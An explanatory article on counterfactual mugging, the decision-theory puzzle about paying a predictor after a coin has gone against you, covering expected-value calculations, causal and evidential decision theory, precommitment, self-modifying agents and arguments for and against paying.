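# Counterfactual mugging: is it rational to pay when the coin has already gone against you?

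## What is counterfactual mugging?

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Vladimir Nesov posed it in March 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking. A stranger asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. The stranger would have given you $10,000 if a coin had landed the other way, but only if you are someone who pays when it lands this way. The payer's only reward is counterfactual, meaning that it would have happened under other circumstances but did not. Decision theorists still disagree about whether it is rational to pay.

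### Nesov's story

The stranger, whom Nesov names Omega, is a predictor: a being that can work out what you would do, even in situations that never happen. Omega tells you that it decided to toss a fair coin and ask you for $100 if it came up tails. The coin came up tails, so it asks you for the money. Whether you pay will affect nothing else. Omega also tells you that on heads it would have asked you for nothing, and would have given you $10,000 only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails.

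Nesov adds several conditions, each of which rules out an easy answer. The predictor is completely honest and does not twist its words, so you cannot refuse because you suspect a swindle. The deal happens only once and you will never meet the predictor again, so you cannot pay now in the hope of collecting next time. Most important, you first hear of the game after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

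In a postscript, Nesov also rules out a reason for paying based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. If the toss were a quantum event, a version of you might be collecting $10,000 in another branch, and your $100 would seem to pay for a real person's gain. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, so you can ignore the few where it lands differently.

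You choose whether to pay only if the coin lands tails, but the predictor's forecast of that choice affects what you get only if the coin lands heads. In that case, the forecast alone determines whether you receive the prize.

### Two sums that disagree

Comparing paying with refusing requires calculating each option's expected value, which is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, but she has a 90% chance of passing, which she rates at 1, and a 10% chance of failing, which she rates at −8. The expected value of studying is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. If she doesn't study, she has fun, but she has only a 20% chance of passing, which she rates at 5, and an 80% chance of failing, which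 she rates at −2. The expected value of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The student's numbers are utilities, which measure how much each outcome matters to the person choosing. Nesov uses dollars, as though every dollar mattered equally. This simplification is harmless here for anyone who can spare $100, because the prize is a hundred times the cost.

Call an agent who hands over the $100 when asked a payer, and one who does not a refuser. Their fortunes are as follows.

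| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuser | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, a payer's expected gain is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, so anyone who wants money would much rather be a payer than a refuser.

But in the story you choose after the toss, when you already know that the coin fell tails. Ordinarily you would update on this, which means replacing your earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what you have learned. Suppose someone rolls a die out of your sight. The probability that it shows a six is 1/6. If you then learn that the number is even, the probability rises to 1/3, because a six is one of three even numbers. Learning that the coin fell tails takes the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0, which changes the expected value of paying.

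| When you do the sum | Probability of heads | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.5 | 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × (−$100) = +$4,950 | $0 |
| After tails | 0 | 0 × $10,000 + 1 × (−$100) = −$100 | $0 |

The arithmetic in both lines is correct, and they differ only in the probability of heads. Economists call a judgement made before a result is known ex ante, and one made afterwards ex post. A $1 ticket with an even chance of winning $10 is a good buy ex ante and a wasted dollar ex post if it loses. The ticket isn't puzzling, because the buyer pays before the draw and has nothing left to decide if it loses. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for payment after the coin toss, so you have to decide ex post whether to honour a bet that was favourable ex ante but that you never agreed to.

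The dispute is over which calculation should decide whether to pay. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from July 2009, sides with paying but expresses discomfort with the justification, which multiplies each payoff by 0.5 even though it is hard to say where the 0.5s come from once the coin has landed. Similar doubts appeared immediately in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*. One commenter argued that rational people update on new information, so it is irrational to keep behaving like your earlier self, who lacked the information you have now. Another held that "What would you do in this situation?" and "What would you like to precommit to doing in it?" ought to be the same question for a rational agent. Most of the later debate develops one of these two arguments.

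### Acts, policies and precommitment

The payer's advantage depends on the difference between an act and a policy. An act is a single choice in a single situation, such as taking an umbrella this morning. A policy is a rule that assigns a choice to every situation you might face, such as taking an umbrella whenever rain is forecast. In Nesov's game you choose only when the predictor asks you for money, so there are just two policies: pay if asked, and refuse if asked. If the coin lands heads, the predictor's gift depends on which policy you have.

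To reach the expected value of $4,950, you have to keep the probabilities you had before the toss and also count the $10,000 in favour of your present choice. A critic of paying can reject either step, so the dispute is not simply between people who evaluate policies and people who evaluate acts. If you evaluate policies but update on tails first, heads has probability 0, the policy of paying has an expected value of −$100, and you refuse. If you keep the old probabilities but credit an act only with what it causes, paying on tails has no effect on the heads outcome. Its expected value is then 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50, and you refuse again.

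Precommitment, which means binding oneself in advance to a later act, would remove the dilemma. In Nesov's example, you know about the deal beforehand and sign a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if the predictor asks for $100 and you refuse. After tails, you would have to choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000, so you would pay even if you considered only the outcomes still possible after the coin toss. The predictor would foresee this and would therefore have given you $10,000 on heads.

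According to the LessWrong wiki, people generally agree that you should precommit to paying if you can, and disagree only about what to do if you did not. Schwarz makes the same point about a related puzzle and explains why people agree so easily. Binding yourself, in his sense, turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan. Your future self then makes no decision, so the wisdom of binding yourself doesn't settle what someone who is still free to decide should do. In Nesov's version, you hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you have signed no contract and must decide for yourself whether to hand over the $100.

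### Causal and evidential decision theory

Counterfactual mugging is related to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Philosophers use Newcomb's problem to distinguish the two leading theories of rational choice. A predictor has set out a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it foresaw that you would take both.

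Under causal decision theory (CDT), the rational act is the one with the best expected causal effects. The predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before you chose, so your choice cannot change its contents. Taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 better off either way, so it is the rational choice under CDT.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. Taking one box is good news because it is strong evidence that the million is there. With 95% confidence in the predictor, Schwarz's textbook calculates an expected value of 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for two, so EDT recommends taking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the contrast between causal and evidential decision theory as one between efficacy and auspiciousness, and favors efficacy.

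In Newcomb's problem you don't know what is in the opaque box when you choose, but in Nesov's you already know that the coin fell tails. Paying therefore neither causes anything good nor gives you evidence of anything good, and on the usual reading both CDT and EDT imply that you should refuse. This makes counterfactual mugging a harder test than the better-known Newcomb's problem, because someone who takes one box can still expect to become rich, while someone who pays the predictor knows they will end up $100 poorer.

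### Beggars, gods and a card game

A forerunner of Nesov's problem appeared in 2007, when the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported an idea of Josh von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley who had been thinking about Newcomb's problem. Von Korff proposed that one should plan all one's future decisions now, to maximise expected utility as calculated now, and then stick to the plan. Easwaran also passed on a story in which this rule has a strange consequence.

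The setting is Ancient Greece. Every day a traveller on the road meets either a beggar or a god. On meeting a beggar, the traveller can give him a penny or not. A god hands the traveller a gold coin, but only if the traveller would have given a penny had there been a beggar there instead. The beggar stands where Nesov's tails stands, and the god where heads does. A selfish traveller face to face with a beggar seems to have no reason to give anything. Von Korff's rule nevertheless recommends giving, provided that

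chance of a god × value of the gold coin > chance of a beggar × value of a penny.

If the gold coin is worth 1,000 pennies, generosity is the better plan as long as gods turn up on more than one day in 1,001. By the same calculation, with Nesov's $10,000 to win and $100 to lose, being a payer is the better plan before the toss as long as the chance of heads is more than 1 in 101, which is far lower than a fair coin's 1 in 2.

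Easwaran found it very odd to hand over a penny in the actual world so that one's counterpart in another possible world could receive gold, though he granted that it seemed the best overall plan for someone who did not yet know whom he would meet. Von Korff replied that if this were the only way people got food, everyone would see that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread. His reply relies on the traveller in his story going out every day, so that he can expect to meet gods as well as beggars over a lifetime. Nesov's story has only one meeting, and the coin has already gone against the person asked to pay.

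A more recent version is a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about. The paper treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the LessWrong wiki credits the game to Scott Garrabrant. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to a second player. This player can predict how Alice behaves but cannot watch her once she has drawn. He then states his honest probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars: nothing if he is sure the card is low, 25 cents if he thinks the chances are even, and $1 if he is sure it is high.

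Suppose Alice draws a low card. Showing it cuts her loss to zero, and at that moment she seems to have no reason not to. But if she is the sort of player who shows low cards, hiding a high card gives it away, and she loses $1 whenever she draws one, for an average loss of 50 cents. A player who never shows her card loses 25 cents every time. Alice can get this lower average only by keeping her low cards hidden too, accepting a 25-cent loss she could have avoided. According to the wiki, Garrabrant prefers this version because Nesov's feels like a trick, whereas Alice creates the predicament herself by wanting to keep a secret.

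## Why does paying look irrational?

People who first hear Nesov's story often find the answer obvious, but they disagree about what it is. Among the first readers of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reported a gut response of "Hell no!", and another would hand over the money "of course". A third also favored paying, but couldn't imagine having leapt to that answer a couple of years earlier, before reading the forum.

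Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment that measures how common each reaction is. According to the LessWrong wiki, the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued that most people say yes to paying if the predictor is a regular part of the world and often makes such requests, but the wiki gives no figures. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports anecdotally that many undergraduates who would take only the opaque box agreed, after some discussion, that they should also take only one box if both were transparent. That is a similar sacrifice to paying on tails, because they would be leaving behind $1,000 they could see. But their answers were hypothetical, and one of Nesov's commenters doubted that people can predict what they would do with real money at stake.

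It is also hard to find an academic philosopher who defends refusing in Nesov's own case. Philosophers have mostly argued about Newcomb's problem and its relatives, so a defense of refusing has to combine their arguments with those of Nesov's readers.

### Paying brings you nothing

The simplest argument for refusing rests on the premise that an act is worth only what it brings about. After tails, paying brings about only the loss of $100.

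People sometimes pay for a gamble that has already lost, as in an example from one of Nesov's commenters. A company is selling a hundred $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. When only two are left and the prize is still unclaimed, your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Several readers thought you should pay him, and one pointed out that the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others replied that Bob is a friend you will see again, and that you want to encourage such favours. Paying Bob therefore does some good, unlike paying the predictor. Bob's purchase also didn't depend on a forecast that you would repay him.

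Nesov's postscript removes such benefits by stipulating that you will never meet the predictor again and that hardly any parallel world contains a version of you who wins. He says only that the coin lands the same way in the "overwhelming" majority of worlds. If you cared equally about your counterparts in every branch, paying would break even if the coin landed heads in 1 in 101 branches, so it would have to land tails in more than 99% of them for paying to be a loss overall.

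A deterministic coin can still count as fair in your expected-value calculation. A comment under Nesov's post explains that the coin only needs to have even odds as far as you know. The predictor could even plan to toss it a thousand years from now, foresee tails, and ask for the money today. The only restriction is that the predictor's foreknowledge must not influence its decision to offer the deal. Heads was never going to happen, so the 0.5 in the calculation describes only your earlier ignorance.

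This makes paying harder to justify, even for someone who evaluates more than single acts. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a version of causal decision theory that also evaluates rules and dispositions by their effects. According to a footnote in the LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, this proposal still doesn't recommend paying when the coin is deterministic. Once you learn that the coin fell tails, a disposition to pay has no good effects in any world you still consider possible.

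The postscript does leave open the possibility that you are a simulation the predictor is running to find out what the real you would do. In that case, paying could still win the real you $10,000.

The payer can accept everything the refuser says about effects and still reject the premise. The predictor would have based its gift on what you do when it asks, so the payer argues that the value of paying includes what that choice would have earned on heads. The two sides disagree about whether a benefit that nobody ever receives can count in favour of an act that doesn't cause it.

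### You know more than you did before the toss

A refuser can also argue that a rational person uses all the information they have. The payer seems to violate this principle by still giving heads a weight of 0.5 in their calculation, like a doctor who has seen a patient's test result but prescribes as though the test were still pending.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham answers a similar complaint about cohesive decision theory, a rule he describes in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under this rule, you use your initial probabilities to compare complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every situation you might face. You then do what the best strategy prescribes for your current situation. Several people objected to Meacham that you should do what seems reasonable by your current probabilities, not your initial ones.

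Meacham replies that the objection depends on what "reasonable" means. If it means maximising expected utility with current probabilities, the objector has assumed the theory in dispute. If it means following the cohesive rule, the agent is already being reasonable. The rule also doesn't ignore what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts depending on the information she receives. The doctor's best strategy before the test is to treat whichever disease the test reveals, so a doctor who follows it uses the result as any other doctor would.

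In the doctor's case, planning in advance and updating on the result lead to the same treatment, because each patient's recovery depends only on the treatment that patient gets. In Nesov's game they lead to different choices, because your winnings on heads depend on what you would do on tails. A payer can therefore say that they do use the coin's result, since they pay on tails and wait for a prize on heads.

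This reply shows that paying isn't simply forgetful, but it doesn't show that paying is right. Meacham judges a decision rule by whether its prescriptions are intuitively correct, and people's intuitions about Nesov's case conflict. The payer also has to explain why some knowledge may affect the choice of strategy while other knowledge may not. One of Nesov's commenters, who favoured paying, proposed doing whatever your past self would have precommitted to "given perfect knowledge". The commenter then noticed that perfect knowledge would include how the coin lands, and a past self who knew it would land tails would have committed to refusing. The rule recommends paying only if the past self knows everything about the predictor and its terms but doesn't know the coin's result. Payers and refusers still disagree about whether there is a principled reason to draw the line there.

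### The chance to precommit has passed

Nearly everyone agrees that if you had known about the game beforehand, you should have committed to paying. Someone who refuses to pay can accept this and still deny that a good reason to make a commitment is a reason to act as though you had made it. One of Nesov's commenters complained that the game rewards committing in advance, but the predictor asks for the commitment after the coin toss.

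Suppose an insurer visits you at the end of a year in which your house didn't burn down. It asks for the premium on a policy you never bought, and it truthfully tells you that it would have paid out after a fire because it predicted that you would pay this bill. Even if the cover might have been a bargain in January, most people would feel in December that they owed the insurer nothing.

Schwarz's account of binding supports this argument. Schwarz holds that a bound agent merely carries out a plan, so a rational agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem without rationally deciding to. By the same reasoning, someone who had bound themselves to pay the predictor would hand over the $100 without deciding to.

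Binding matters in other puzzles too. Meacham discusses one from a 2004 paper by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on without end, all within two minutes. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the rest. But if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, a loss of 10 units, while the whole apple is worth only 1. If she decides piece by piece, she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had taken none. She would stop after some finite number if she could bind herself.

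Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's decision theory isn't at fault, and that her disaster shows only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. A refuser could likewise say that he misses out on a favourable bet in Nesov's game because he had no chance to commit. Meacham rejects this kind of defence because someone who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and a theory's good results there don't excuse its bad results here. Other rules, including the cohesive one, avoid those results without any binding. But if the two problems really are different, the payer can't assume that the right answer to one is also the right answer to the other.

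The payer's most direct reply is that you don't need to have foreseen this particular game, because you can decide now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* calls this "the great commitment" and presents it as tautologically beneficial. But the post concedes a lot to the refuser by separating the study of rational choice from the study of commitments. It treats acts like paying as loyalty to one's past self, which may be irrational when the time comes. The post adds that this isn't its author's preferred view, and that LessWrong's usual way of thinking is closer to the truth.

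A general commitment might not leave you better off, either. Schwarz imagines a demon who offers you two boxes, and who has put a million dollars in the opaque one only if you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both of the demon's boxes. People with a settled disposition to take one box in the original problem get $1,000, and those disposed to take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than Newcomb's predictor.

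Nesov's commenters invented No-mega, a character who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose you will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is No-mega is *p*. Before the meeting, being a payer is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and being a refuser is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%.

A payer can answer that the two characters aren't equally likely. One reader told Schwarz that people often reward others for being trustworthy, while demons who punish it are rare. That may justify a habit of being trustworthy with the people around you, but it gives less support to a commitment about a predictor you had never heard of and will meet only once. Even if the general commitment is wise, the person in Nesov's story may never have made it. The payer still has to explain why someone is bound by a commitment they should have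 made but didn't.

### The refuser ends up richer

The LessWrong slogan "Rationalists should win" means that a way of deciding can't be rational if it predictably leaves you worse off, however elegant the reasoning. The slogan might seem to support paying, since people who pay have higher expected winnings before the toss. According to the LessWrong wiki, Nesov pointed out that it could also count against paying. After tails, you have $100 more if you refuse in every world consistent with what you know.

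Being someone who would refuse also doesn't change your chance of being asked for money, because the coin decides that in Nesov's game. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, by contrast, someone who would take both boxes will almost never see a million dollars, because the predictor will have left the box empty.

Imagine that 100 payers and 100 refusers each play once, each with their own coin, and that exactly half of each group get heads. The 50 payers who get heads collect $500,000 in total, and the 50 who get tails lose $5,000. The payers are $495,000 ahead as a group, and the refusers have won and lost nothing. But among the 100 people who got tails, each payer has lost $100 and each refuser has lost nothing. When the predictor asks you for money, you know that you are one of the people who got tails.

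The payer will object that ending up richer doesn't prove you chose well, since turning down a very favourable lottery ticket is a mistake even if the ticket would have lost. The refuser can reply that it is a mistake only because you don't yet know the result.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about Newcomb's problem, in which people who take one box tend to end up richer. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the usual defence of taking both boxes, which is that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich without making them rational. Schwarz gives an everyday case in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A man with a secret would be better off paying a blackmailer than exposing them both, and the blackmailer knows this. If the man were irrational enough to expose them both anyway, threatening him would not be in the blackmailer's interest. His irrationality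 would protect him, but exposing them both would still be a bad choice.

Meacham finds Gibbard and Harper's defence unsatisfying because it shows only that causal decision theory is consistent with itself. He thinks the argument from wealth gets its force from the conflict that arises when someone expects in advance that one choice will make them richer, then makes the other. A refuser who had considered Nesov's game before the toss would face this conflict. The person in the story never had that earlier expectation, so the charge of conflict applies to them only if we ask what they would have expected. Whether refusing counts as winning therefore depends on whether you count only the actual outcome or also the outcomes that once seemed possible.

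### Caring only about what actually happens

The last argument for refusing is about values, since you may not care about money that nobody receives. This needn't be selfish. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 that you would otherwise give to a famine charity, and would have given the charity $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. If you care only about what actually happens to people who exist, you will still refuse, because the charity will never receive the $10,000 and can still use the $100.

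A payer can't easily call this preference irrational in itself. Decision theory, as Meacham describes it, recommends acts based on an agent's probabilities and the values the agent places on possible outcomes. It doesn't usually specify which outcomes people should value. The payer can point out that the refuser cared about the heads outcome before the toss, but the refuser will answer that they cared only because it might still happen.

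The payer's best reply is to look for a conflict between the refuser's attitudes at different times. Refusers who knew about the game before the toss would gladly spend money to commit themselves to paying, and afterwards they would wish they were free to refuse. But when Meacham discusses whether a decision rule should endorse the behaviour of someone who follows it, he makes an exception for people whose values will change. His example is an agent who cares about the happiness of all sentient beings but expects to care only about money later. If she would rather not act on her later values, that doesn't count against her decision rule. If learning that the coin fell tails changes what refusers care about, their earlier and later selves differ in the same way, and neither has to be irrational.

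The refuser could instead say that their values never changed, because they always cared about whichever world turned out to be real. Then only their information has changed, and the payer can ask why the refuser would ever want to restrain a later self who has the same values and knows more. The refuser can answer that the later self also faces a different choice, because committing to pay before the toss can improve the chance of a prize, but after tails there is no prize left to win.

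The payer can call the refuser irrational only by assuming that a rational person's choices over time must fit the plan that would have seemed best at the start. Someone who rejects this principle can have consistent preferences at every moment and still refuse. They can agree that they would have been better off in expectation as a payer without seeing any reason to hand over the $100.

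## What are the arguments for paying, and do they succeed?

Refusers can accept nearly everything that defenders of paying say about the time before the toss. To persuade them, a defender has to show why what looked best before the toss should guide your choice after tails. Defenders have argued that choosing to pay and promising beforehand to pay answer the same question, that a refuser able to rewrite itself would become a payer, and that payers end up richer. They have also redesigned the game so that the payer ends up better off whichever way the coin lands.

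### What you would promise and what you should do

One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* suggested imagining that the coin had landed the other way. The predictor apologises and says it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to hand over $100. You would certainly wish you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, both results are equally likely, so you should want to be that sort of person. The commenter concluded that if you want to be someone who pays when asked, you had better pay when you are asked.

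Wishing you had been willing to pay doesn't by itself show that paying is rational, as another reader pointed out by swapping the sums. Suppose the predictor would have given you $100 if you had been willing to pay $10,000 had the coin landed the other way. You would wish you had been willing, because you would now be $100 richer. But before the toss that bet was worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950, so you were right not to want it.

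Someone in the same thread replied that the odds matter. If the chance of facing the $10,000 demand were one in a billion, being willing to pay would cost you a thousandth of a cent on average and bring in almost $100. That is correct, but regret then counts only after you weight it by the odds before the toss. This returns the payer to the $4,950 calculation, which the refuser has already declined to use.

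The argument for paying depends mainly on the step from wanting to be a payer to actually paying. Defenders of this step hold that "what would you commit to?" and "what will you do?" are the same question for a rational agent. One of Nesov's readers objected that the questions describe different situations, because you can commit only if you hear about the game before you know the result, and the person in the story hears about both together. A defender answered that whatever reasoning leads you to keep the $100 in some situation should also lead you to plan, in advance, to keep it there. Refusers break this rule, since they would plan to pay and then not do it.

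The philosopher James Joyce has given the best-known defence of people who act against the disposition they wish they had, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008). In Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist offers you $1,000, having put $1,000,000 in your bank account last week if he predicted that you would refuse. Irene refuses and is rich, while Rachel takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more. When Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her, Rachel admits that she does, but says she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice. Irene could have had $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, whereas Rachel could have had nothing or $1,000, and she took the larger sum. On this view, a disposition can be worth having even though the act it leads to is a mistake.

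Yudkowsky replies that you should never end up envying someone's mere choices, and that if you envy an act, you should do it yourself. The psychologist cares only about what Irene would do, not how she reasoned, so Rachel could have had the million by choosing as Irene did.

This is a strong reply in Newcomb's problem, but it helps the payer much less in Nesov's game. After tails, a payer and a refuser have exactly the same options, and the refuser has no reason to envy someone who is about to lose $100. If anything, the payer might envy the refuser. After heads, refusers do have something to envy, but nobody asks them for money, so there is no act for them to copy. The payer would have to say that you should avoid envying a whole policy, and refusers don't accept that we should be judging policies.

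Philosophers who judge acts by the plans they belong to have also disagreed about how an act's rationality depends on the plan. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Preston Greene compares three of their proposals. David Gauthier first held that you should carry out a plan if following it maximised your expected utility at some earlier time. Greene points out that Gauthier didn't specify the earlier time. On this view, you should pay in Nesov's game if that time is before the toss and refuse if it is after.

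Gauthier later retreated to a weaker rule, under which you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Paying after tails leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never planned to pay, so this rule favours refusing. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to her resolutions, so she would pay if she had resolved to, but the person in Nesov's story had no chance to resolve anything. Meacham's cohesive rule compares strategies using your initial probabilities and needs only a hypothetical commitment, so it is the only one of these proposals that can require payment from someone who had no warning.

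Whether it would have been rational to commit to paying and whether it is rational to pay now have the same answer only for people who already act on commitments they would have made. The argument does show that people who refuse to pay need one standard for planning and another for acting, but Joyce's example of Rachel shows how someone can hold both without contradicting herself.

### Agents that would rewrite themselves

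Yudkowsky responded to Nesov's puzzle with an argument from his work on artificial intelligence. He wrote that an agent that doesn't hand over the money "will self-modify to give $100 in situations like this". He added that he spends little time on decision theories that are unstable under reflection, meaning those whose followers would choose to abandon them.

Imagine a program that can edit its own code and would refuse to pay. It realises that a predictor may play Nesov's game with it tomorrow. The game has an expected value of $0 if the program remains a refuser and $4,950 if it becomes a payer. The edit costs almost nothing, so the program makes itself a payer. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not want to replace its own decision rule, so the refusing program is not reflectively consistent.

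This argument is attractive because it starts from the refuser's own way of deciding. The LessWrong wiki's entry on updateless decision theory applies it to the two leading theories, CDT and EDT, whose followers refuse when the predictor asks them but would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand. One commenter worried that special rules for such games would clutter a program. Yudkowsky answered that the program needs no special rules, because it can always do what it would have committed itself to do.

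The obvious objection is that this argument shows what kind of agent to become, not what to do if you haven't become one. A participant in *Precommitting to paying Omega*, a LessWrong discussion from the day after Nesov's post, pointed out that you would have to change your brain before the situation comes up. A programmer building a machine today has good reason to make it pay, but when you face the predictor after tails, it is too late to change yourself in order to win.

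It can also be sensible to make yourself worse at reasoning. If someone offered you a million dollars to take a pill that made you believe the moon was made of cheese, you should probably take it, but the belief would still be silly.

The payer can reply that a belief should be judged by whether it is true, which the eccentric's money doesn't change, whereas an act should be judged only by how well it serves the agent's goals. The program's own goals favoured the edit, so it seems odd to call the edited program's behaviour a mistake. The refuser will say that those goals favoured the edit given what the program knew last night, and that it knows more today.

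The AI researcher Abram Demski takes reflective consistency seriously, but in the comments under his post *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) he doesn't treat every wish to rewrite yourself as a sign of a flaw. If a predictor threatened everything you hold dear unless you turned yourself into some particular agent, you would comply, but that wouldn't show that you had been deciding badly. Demski tentatively suggests a narrower test, under which an agent is inconsistent if it regrets the decisions it will make after foreseeable changes in its beliefs that come from its normal operation. Learning how a coin landed is such a change. A refuser who sees Nesov's game coming therefore fails the test, but one who hears of the game only after the coin lands tails had no such decision to regret in advance.

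A more technical difficulty is that a refuser who follows CDT would rewrite itself to pay only some predictors. A CDT agent cares about what its acts cause, and rewriting itself can affect only later predictions. Suppose it can edit itself on Tuesday, and the coin toss is on Friday. If the predictor will examine it on Wednesday, the edit is worth making because it will cause the predictor to forecast payment. If the predictor examined it on Monday and has already written down its forecast, the edit can't win the $10,000 and can only cost the agent $100 if the coin lands tails. The CDT agent therefore doesn't want to pay that predictor, even though the coin hasn't been tossed yet.

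An EDT agent would make the edit in both cases, provided the predictor was good enough to have foreseen it, because turning itself into a payer would be evidence that the predictor wrote down on Monday that it would pay. Once the agent has learned that the coin fell tails, though, it has no more reason to change than the CDT agent has.

| When the predictor examines the agent | What the agent knows about the coin on Tuesday | Would a CDT agent become a payer? | Would an EDT agent? |
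|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Monday | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Either day | It fell tails | No | No |

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) calls the agent that a theory X would recommend becoming "Son of X", and points out that this agent's commitments depend on what X endorsed at the time of the change. If a CDT agent makes the change on Tuesday, the new agent pays predictors who examined it after Tuesday and refuses to pay any others, however accurate they are.

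Payers tend to find it absurd that the timing of a forecast should matter, because a forecast made on Monday can be just as reliable as one made on Wednesday. They may well be right, but their objection relies on standards the refuser doesn't accept. The self-modification argument was attractive because it seemed to need only the refuser's own standards, and by those standards a CDT agent has a reason to pay some predictors and not others.

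The argument also doesn't cover cases in which nobody ever had a reason to become a payer. Benja Fallenstein described one in an April 2010 LessWrong post, "Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory", which is the theory that you should follow the policy that looked best before you learned anything. In Fallenstein's example, a predictor's coin fell tails a million years ago, and the predictor would have made the sky green if it had fallen heads. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so no one has ever been able to gain by becoming a payer, and Fallenstein concluded that you should refuse. Fallenstein later decided that you should pay even then, but for reasons that go beyond self-modification and concern which earlier point of view a payer should adopt.

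Work on stable agents has continued, mainly because people who build AI systems want to know whether a system will keep the properties they gave it. Demski returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Understanding Trust* (2025), which sketches mathematical results about when agents preserve their own properties, for several versions of updateless decision theory. Such results can show that an agent will keep a rule of paying, but not that the rule is rational, because a badly designed agent, such as one that refuses every request and never edits itself, can also keep its rule forever.

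### Payers are richer on average

Yudkowsky's post on Newcomb's problem starts from the slogan that rationalists should win. He proposes to look at who gets rich and work out from that what is reasonable, rather than deciding what is reasonable first.

Greene turns this attitude into a method. He compares decision theorists to pharmaceutical scientists, who find out what a medicine does by giving it to patients and comparing the results. Decision theorists can do the same with thought experiments by describing everything the agent believes about the situation, imagining a world in which those beliefs are accurate and the agent can calculate without limit, and working out how well people do on average.

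In Newcomb's problem, which choice does better depends on what you vary. If you vary the act and hold the contents of the boxes constant, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If you vary the decision theory people follow, starting early enough to affect the prediction, people whose theory recommends one box tend to get $1 million, and people whose theory recommends two tend to get $1,000. Greene argues for varying the theory. He thinks that if we give people the same goals and remove all differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd for their rationality to hold them back.

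Greene also answers the complaint that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor pays people for a predicted act, whether or not that act is rational. Someone who thinks it rational to take both boxes should therefore accept that rational people do worse there. Greene excludes games that single out a theory by name. We learn as little about CDT from a demon who kills everyone who follows it as we learn about a drug from a trial in which someone poisons the patients who took it. This doesn't exclude No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay, because he too responds to a predicted act.

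Greene's main examples are Newcomb's problem and its relatives, but his method applies easily to Nesov's game. An experiment would give some people a theory that recommends paying and others a theory that recommends refusing. The predictor would examine them all, and each person would get a coin toss. The payers would average $4,950 and the refusers nothing. Greene would start the experiment before the toss because his method starts when people can adopt a theory. He does the same for Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, counting both the people who see a million dollars and those who see an empty box.

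Refusers answer that among people who got tails, those who refuse are richer. With the transparent boxes, comparing only the people who see a million dollars would be misleading, like judging a heart drug only by the patients who survived, because the predictor has already excluded nearly everyone who would take both boxes.

In Nesov's game the comparison is fair because the coin excludes nobody. It is more like looking separately at vaccinated people who were never exposed to the virus, for whom the vaccine did nothing except cause a sore arm. That doesn't make the vaccine a bad idea, but nobody who knew for certain that they would never be exposed would get it.

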